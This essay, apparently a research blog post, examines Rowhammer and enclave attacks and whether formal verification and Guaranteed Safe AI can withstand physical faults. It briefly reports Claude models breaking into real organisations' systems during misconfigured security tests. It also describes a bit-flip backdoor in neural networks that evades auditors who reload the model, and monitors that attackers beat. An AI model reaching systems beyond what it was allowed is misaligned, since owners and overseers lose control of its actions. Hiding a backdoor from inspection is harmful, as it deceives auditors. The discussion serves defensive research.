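The next generation of memory, DDR5, resisted existing attacks for some time. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that this was because DDR5's version of TRR has considerably fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. The paper then introduced an attack that stays synchronised with the refreshes long enough to exploit the remaining blind spots. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and took full control of a computer in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the tests covered only SK Hynix memory on one AMD platform.

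A newer defence, per-row activation counting (PRAC), counts how often each row is activated, which removes the blind spots that come from tracking only a few rows. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as a deterministic way to detect Rowhammer. But its designers still have to choose a safe limit for the count and decide which rows to refresh when a row reaches it. RowPress showed that the safe limit depends on how long rows stay open, and Half-Double and ColumnDisturb showed that the rows at risk can be further away than expected.

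### Attacks on GPU memory

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have their own memory. It is harder to hammer than ordinary memory because it responds more slowly and refreshes more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed the first Rowhammer flips in GPU memory, on Nvidia's RTX A6000 workstation card. There were only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but a single well-placed one cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

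Nvidia responded by urging customers to switch on error-correcting memory (ECC), The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair or detect a small number of flips. On the A6000, it can repair one flip in each 16-byte block and detect two. The hardware can mistake three flips for one, in which case it wrongly changes a fourth bit and the program continues with bad data. ECC was a good defence against GPUHammer because that attack produced isolated flips. But Kim and colleagues had warned in 2014 that this kind of code was not fail-safe, after finding a single module with more than 2,000 64-bit words that each contained three vulnerable cells.

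The Toronto group overcame ECC the following year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) described an attack that concentrates on the rows that cause the flips. Earlier GPU attacks had used most of their accesses on decoys to get past the memory's built-in defence. On the A6000, the new method produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer. The table gives the results with ECC switched off and counts multiple flips in four sections of memory on each card.

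| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Also tested with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | No |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | No |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | No |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | Yes |

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, roughly one per hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset, so an attacker could use them to keep the card out of service. ECC also miscorrected one triple bit flip without raising an alarm.

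Detection did not prevent the attacker from using the corrupted data either. After a double flip, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut programs down. In that time, a program could use a corrupted page-table entry to reach the host computer's memory and give itself full control. This worked only if the host had switched off its IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the IOMMU is commonly off on Ubuntu Linux. The triple flip gave full control even with the IOMMU on. The attacker needed about four days to find suitable flips and then less than two minutes to use them. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself during this attack.

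The GPUThor researchers could test their attack with ECC enabled on only one of their four cards, the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reported that the attack took control of the host on all four cards with ECC on.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on the laptop RTX 3080, the RTX 4090, the A10, A30, L4 and L40, or the newer Ada generation of workstation cards. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each, and say these cards may need a more sophisticated attack or may not be vulnerable. Of all the cards they tested, only the A30 had HBM, the type of memory in the accelerators that train the largest AI models. GPUThor is therefore strong evidence against relying on ECC in one generation of workstation cards, but it does not show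 that the hardware in large AI data centres is vulnerable.

### Flipped bits in a neural network

A single flip can do so much damage to a neural network because of the way computers store its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For the weight 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

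Suppose part of a network calculates 0.5a + 0.25b, where a and b are always between −1 and 1. It is easy to prove that the result stays between −0.75 and 0.75. After the flip changes 0.5 to 32,768, the result can reach 32,768.25. The proof still holds for the original network, as Murray and van Oorschot would point out, but the computer is now running a different network.

An attacker can also use flips to plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier designs for such attacks specified which bits to change but failed to model the other bits that hammering would flip at the same time. When Roy, Wang and colleagues tried one of these attacks on real memory in *ROBBIN* (2026), the extra flips cut a classifier's normal accuracy to as little as 52.5%, which would make the tampering obvious.

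In ROBBIN, the attacker starts from the hardware instead, first mapping which bits flip on a particular memory module, then placing the network's weights where those flips together create the backdoor. Roy and colleagues tested the attack on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, with three DDR4 modules in a desktop computer. A small patch in the corner of an image made the networks give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%, compared with 90–94% before the attack.

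The flips account for only part of that success rate, because on an unaltered ResNet-20 the patch alone produced the attacker's answer 49% or 62% of the time, depending on the number format. The attacker also needs a copy of the network, a program running on the same machine and control over where the weights go in memory. Roy and colleagues got similar results with a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, but did not test language models or GPU memory.

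ROBBIN changes only the copy of the network in memory, not the file on disk. An auditor who reloads the model to inspect it therefore removes the backdoor and sees only the original weights.

Roy and colleagues suggest keeping weights out of the parts of memory that tests show are vulnerable. On their three modules, this would mean giving up 7%, 37% and 61% of the memory. It also requires a complete list of vulnerable cells, which is hard to get because some cells flip only occasionally. When Kim and colleagues ran the same test ten times on three modules, between 3% and 5% of the cells that flipped did so only once.

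## Can the physics be put inside the proof?

Omohundro treats Rowhammer as a reason for more formal verification. In an August 2024 reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he wrote that Rowhammer shows what happens when an attacker can reach beneath the digital layer. He thinks attackers are beating defences that people design by hand. Ideally, he would have manufacturers build chips whose behaviour provably matches their digital description. For the many vulnerable chips already in use, he proposes formally modelling the chip's electrodynamics and using the model to describe every access pattern that flips bits. AI would then rewrite programs and prove that they never produce those patterns.

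This fits the 2023 plan better than it may seem. Attackers would not voluntarily have their programs rewritten, but a chip that runs only proof-carrying code could reject any program without the proof.

The pattern of accesses reaching a memory chip depends on more than one program. Caches absorb some reads, other programs use the same chip, and in Half-Double the chip's own protective refreshes did part of the hammering. The proof would therefore have to cover the memory controller, the manufacturer's secret refresh logic and the combined activity of all programs. Engineers could model all of that with the manufacturers' help. It would be harder to complete the list of dangerous patterns, which before 2023 would probably have left out RowPress, where keeping a row open disturbs nearby rows.

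### Known laws and unmeasured chips

Dickson had objected that physics has no complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that it does for this purpose. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. They don't fully cover places like black holes and the early universe, or energies above about 10^11 electron volts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts, so an attacker would struggle to leave the range that the theories cover. A proof also doesn't require simulating every particle. For example, one can prove that the total energy of a weight on a spring is constant, which limits the weight's motion for all time.

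Another commenter doubted Carroll's claim, but also raised an objection that holds even if Carroll is right. Engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations specific to each application, and often rely on measurements because nobody knows exactly how the levels of description connect. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the different kinds of ice that form under pressure.

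A third commenter defended Omohundro, saying that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out. For decades, the main practical method for calculating a semiconductor's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron, gave values that were too low. Everyone in the field knew this, and the commenter took it as a sign that researchers were not adjusting their calculations to get the right answer. But researchers knew the values were too low because they had measured the band gap. The band gap affects how fast charge leaks from a memory cell, so a proof about DRAM would need the measured value.

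Rowhammer involves no unknown physics, but the laws of physics do not give the position of every defect in a particular chip, and cells on one chip differ greatly in how easily they flip. Omohundro accepts that engineers get their models from a combination of theory and experiment, and says better theory reduces the number of experiments. He adds that experiments alone can support a probabilistic guarantee if conditions in use match those in testing. An attacker, however, will look for conditions that nobody tested. Omohundro recognises this too, and concludes that formal models must include the ways their own assumptions could fail, but someone has to find those ways first.

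### Models that allow for more than the chip can do

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, offers a way to reason safely with an inexact model. It describes systems with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks an AI's outputs against both. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that the model has to be accurate but need not be precise. For example, the model might correctly state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature.

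Such a model is a sound over-approximation: it allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Let R be the set of things the real system can do, M the set that the model allows, and S the set of safe behaviours. Then

R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S together imply R ⊆ S

A proof checker can confirm that every behavior the model allows is safe (M ⊆ S). The claim that the model includes everything the real device can do (R ⊆ M) is inductive. Enlarging M makes this claim more likely to be true but makes safety harder to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation only "if feasible".

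Rowhammer shows how difficult the choice of M can be:

| What the model allows | What a proof can show | Effects outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any bit in memory can flip at any time | Almost nothing about a program that relies on memory | None in memory |
| At most two bits flip in each ECC block | ECC repairs or detects every error | GPUThor's triple flip |
| Only immediate neighbours flip, after at least N openings | An attack on PARA succeeds with probability at most (1 − p/2)^N | Half-Double, RowPress, ColumnDisturb |

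We can keep the first model and still prove something useful if the processor checks what it reads from memory. The processor can maintain a tree of cryptographic checksums over memory, store the top of the tree on the chip, and check each value as it reads it. Whatever happens in the DRAM, the processor then either gets the value it last wrote or stops, apart from a negligible chance that corrupted data matches its checksum. This model would have covered RowPress and ColumnDisturb before anyone discovered them. Intel's original SGX, a secure enclave, protected a small region of memory this way. But the checks take time, and Intel left the tree out of the later server version, which had to handle much more memory. An attacker could still stop the machine by flipping bits, and the proof would still assume that the processor's own circuits work correctly.

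Ammann's other safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The error had no proven limit, but a monitor could detect if the real ball behaved differently. The main controller would only have to keep the system in states from which the backup could recover.

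Monitoring with a backup works when a failure is visible and the backup can act in time. ECC is in effect a monitor for memory, yet GPUThor took over a computer between the alarm and the shutdown. Monitoring is even less suited to Spectre, because the victim program's results remain correct and no backup can make a leaked key secret again.

### Bounds that grow until they are useless

An over-approximation can also fail by being too loose. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, doubted that anyone would prove useful bounds for AI models running on GPUs, because the models' results vary slightly between runs and they use several number formats. Omohundro answered that a proof can assign each number an interval certain to contain it, then show that the final interval does not overlap the unsafe region.

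Another commenter replied that in a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the intervals would grow so wide that they would rule out nothing. Omohundro agreed that simple interval arithmetic has this weakness. If x is between 0 and 1, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0.

The error compounds quickly. Suppose two numbers a and b are between −1 and 1, and each round replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two rounds give back a and b. Simple interval arithmetic does not record that the two new numbers are related, so it widens both intervals by a factor of √2 each round. After 100 rounds the true values are again between −1 and 1, but the intervals reach about ±10^15.

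Omohundro pointed to methods that track how numbers are related or divide the input range into smaller pieces, and expected AI provers to find much tighter bounds. The other commenter replied that tracking every relation takes exponential time, and raised the possibility that an adversary who controlled the order in which a GPU adds numbers could steer the AI towards dangerous outputs. In that case the wide bounds would be correct, and no prover could find a safety proof because none would exist. Anyone who runs such a model relies on its rounding errors being random.

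Omohundro's fallback is the 2023 plan to run proved programs instead of the network. The commenter thought requiring this for every dangerous application would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive".

### What the critics get right

Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered object comes with a proof about its behaviour in the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

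Approximate models can still make things much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. This record is weaker evidence about security, because attackers deliberately look for a system's weak points, unlike the wind and traffic that a bridge must withstand.

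Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is a real concern. In the discussion with Omohundro, he added that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He had declined an invitation to co-write the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, partly because he found it too dismissive of other methods.

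Omohundro responded to the talk by arguing that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can act only through a device's intended digital channels, and that only physical attacks need a physical model. Rowhammer is a counterexample, because it does physical damage through ordinary memory reads. Omohundro recognises this in his comments on Rowhammer, so he needs to distinguish effects that software can trigger from those it cannot.

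A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems made the opposite complaint, that people use side channels as an "I win" button in arguments about secure software. Eight years after the discovery of Rowhammer, the commenter said, researchers had reproduced it dozens of times but nobody had reported a real attack. The victim practically has to help by running a stranger's code, the commenter argued, so the sensible response is not to run it.

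This is a fair correction to anyone who concludes from Rowhammer that security is hopeless, since most users have more to fear from stolen passwords. But Tegmark and Omohundro would find the advice hard to follow, because they plan to rely on a proof when running code written by an AI they do not trust. A lack of known attacks by people is also little evidence that a guarantee will hold against something more capable.

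### The record of secure enclaves

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The computer industry's answer is attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running. Secure enclaves provide attestation and are meant to keep keys and computations safe even from the machine's owner. Tegmark and Omohundro named Intel SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave as existing secure hardware. Newer systems, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines from the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to manage them.

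Researchers have repeatedly broken the Intel and AMD systems, but none of the attacks described here concerns Apple's design. Some of the attacks need access to the hardware, which would hinder an AI confined to software but not a company or government trying to evade limits on its own chips.

Other attacks need only software. In 2018, Foreshadow, a relative of Meltdown, read SGX's protected data from the processor's cache and extracted a key used to sign attestation reports. Plundervolt, disclosed in 2019, used the operating system's control over the processor's voltage. Lowering the voltage caused errors in calculations inside an enclave, and the wrong results revealed secret keys. As with Rowhammer, software triggers a physical fault, but the fault is inside the processor, where checksums over memory cannot detect it.

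*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP. When the server starts, a security processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. The attacker changes the chip's internal routing so that these writes go to a graphics card instead. The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the expected ones. Start-up finishes normally, but part of the real table is still uninitialised, so the hypervisor can rewrite the protections.

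The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this exposed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor tested. The team also made a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, but AMD's threat model assumes both may be hostile.

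Skyfall, made public in the same week of November 2026, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. It exploits a circuit that guesses where data is in the cache from a short hash of the data's address. According to *SKYFALL*, earlier attacks used hashes of the virtual addresses that programs see, but AMD's processors also hash physical addresses, so an attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of protected data.

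Physical attacks have become cheap. In 2024, BadRAM defeated SEV-SNP's protections by altering the chip that reports a memory module's size. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used $159 in parts to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The device corrupts a write command so that the memory discards it, then blocks the alert to the processor. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly. The team used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. After one brief visit to install the device, an attacker who controls the server can do the rest in software. DDRop works because these systems encrypt memory without checking that the data is current. The original SGX made that check with a checksum tree.

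This is a poor record for hardware that the 2023 paper offered as an example to follow, but much of it supports Omohundro's case for verification. Mior exploits a fault in the chip's digital design, which a formal model of the routing could have exposed. A formal model of the remote attestation protocol could also have exposed the flaw reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The protocol checks what software a server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine. The internet standards group working on the protocol is now adding formal verification. Plundervolt and Skyfall give Omohundro's case less support, because verifiers would have had to know in advance to model the processor's voltage and its cache predictor.

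### Better provers, same assumptions

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well. In November 2025, Tegmark said that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the code and the proof from a specification, it succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*.

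Dickson granted that AI would help with proofs, but said that the greatest difficulties came earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. Progress in proving theorems does not answer that objection. A better prover can derive more from the assumption that only neighbouring rows are at risk, but it took experiments on real chips to show that the assumption was false.

Assumptions also fail because of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A proof that the test environment was sealed would have had to assume that no such connection existed. That assumption could have been checked without a model of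 electrodynamics, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's point that safety depends on the whole system.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, agreed to bet on a much simpler device, a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed the lock. Hatfield-Dodds expected that nobody would try to build one, or that the attempt would fail in design, manufacture or use. He staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000.

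Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design, with a proof that the lock cannot be mechanically picked, and at least three consistent physical copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If there are no credible attempts, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

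Even for a lock, it was hard to specify what counted as picking it. One commenter asked whether a custom-built device that opened the lock in some unexpected way would count. Another replied that any definition would have unanticipated holes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the task. The two bettors left disputes to an arbiter.

Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, and the first deadline is 31 December 2026. If he loses because nobody built a lock, the loss will be better evidence of how little effort people have put into physical verification than of whether it can work.
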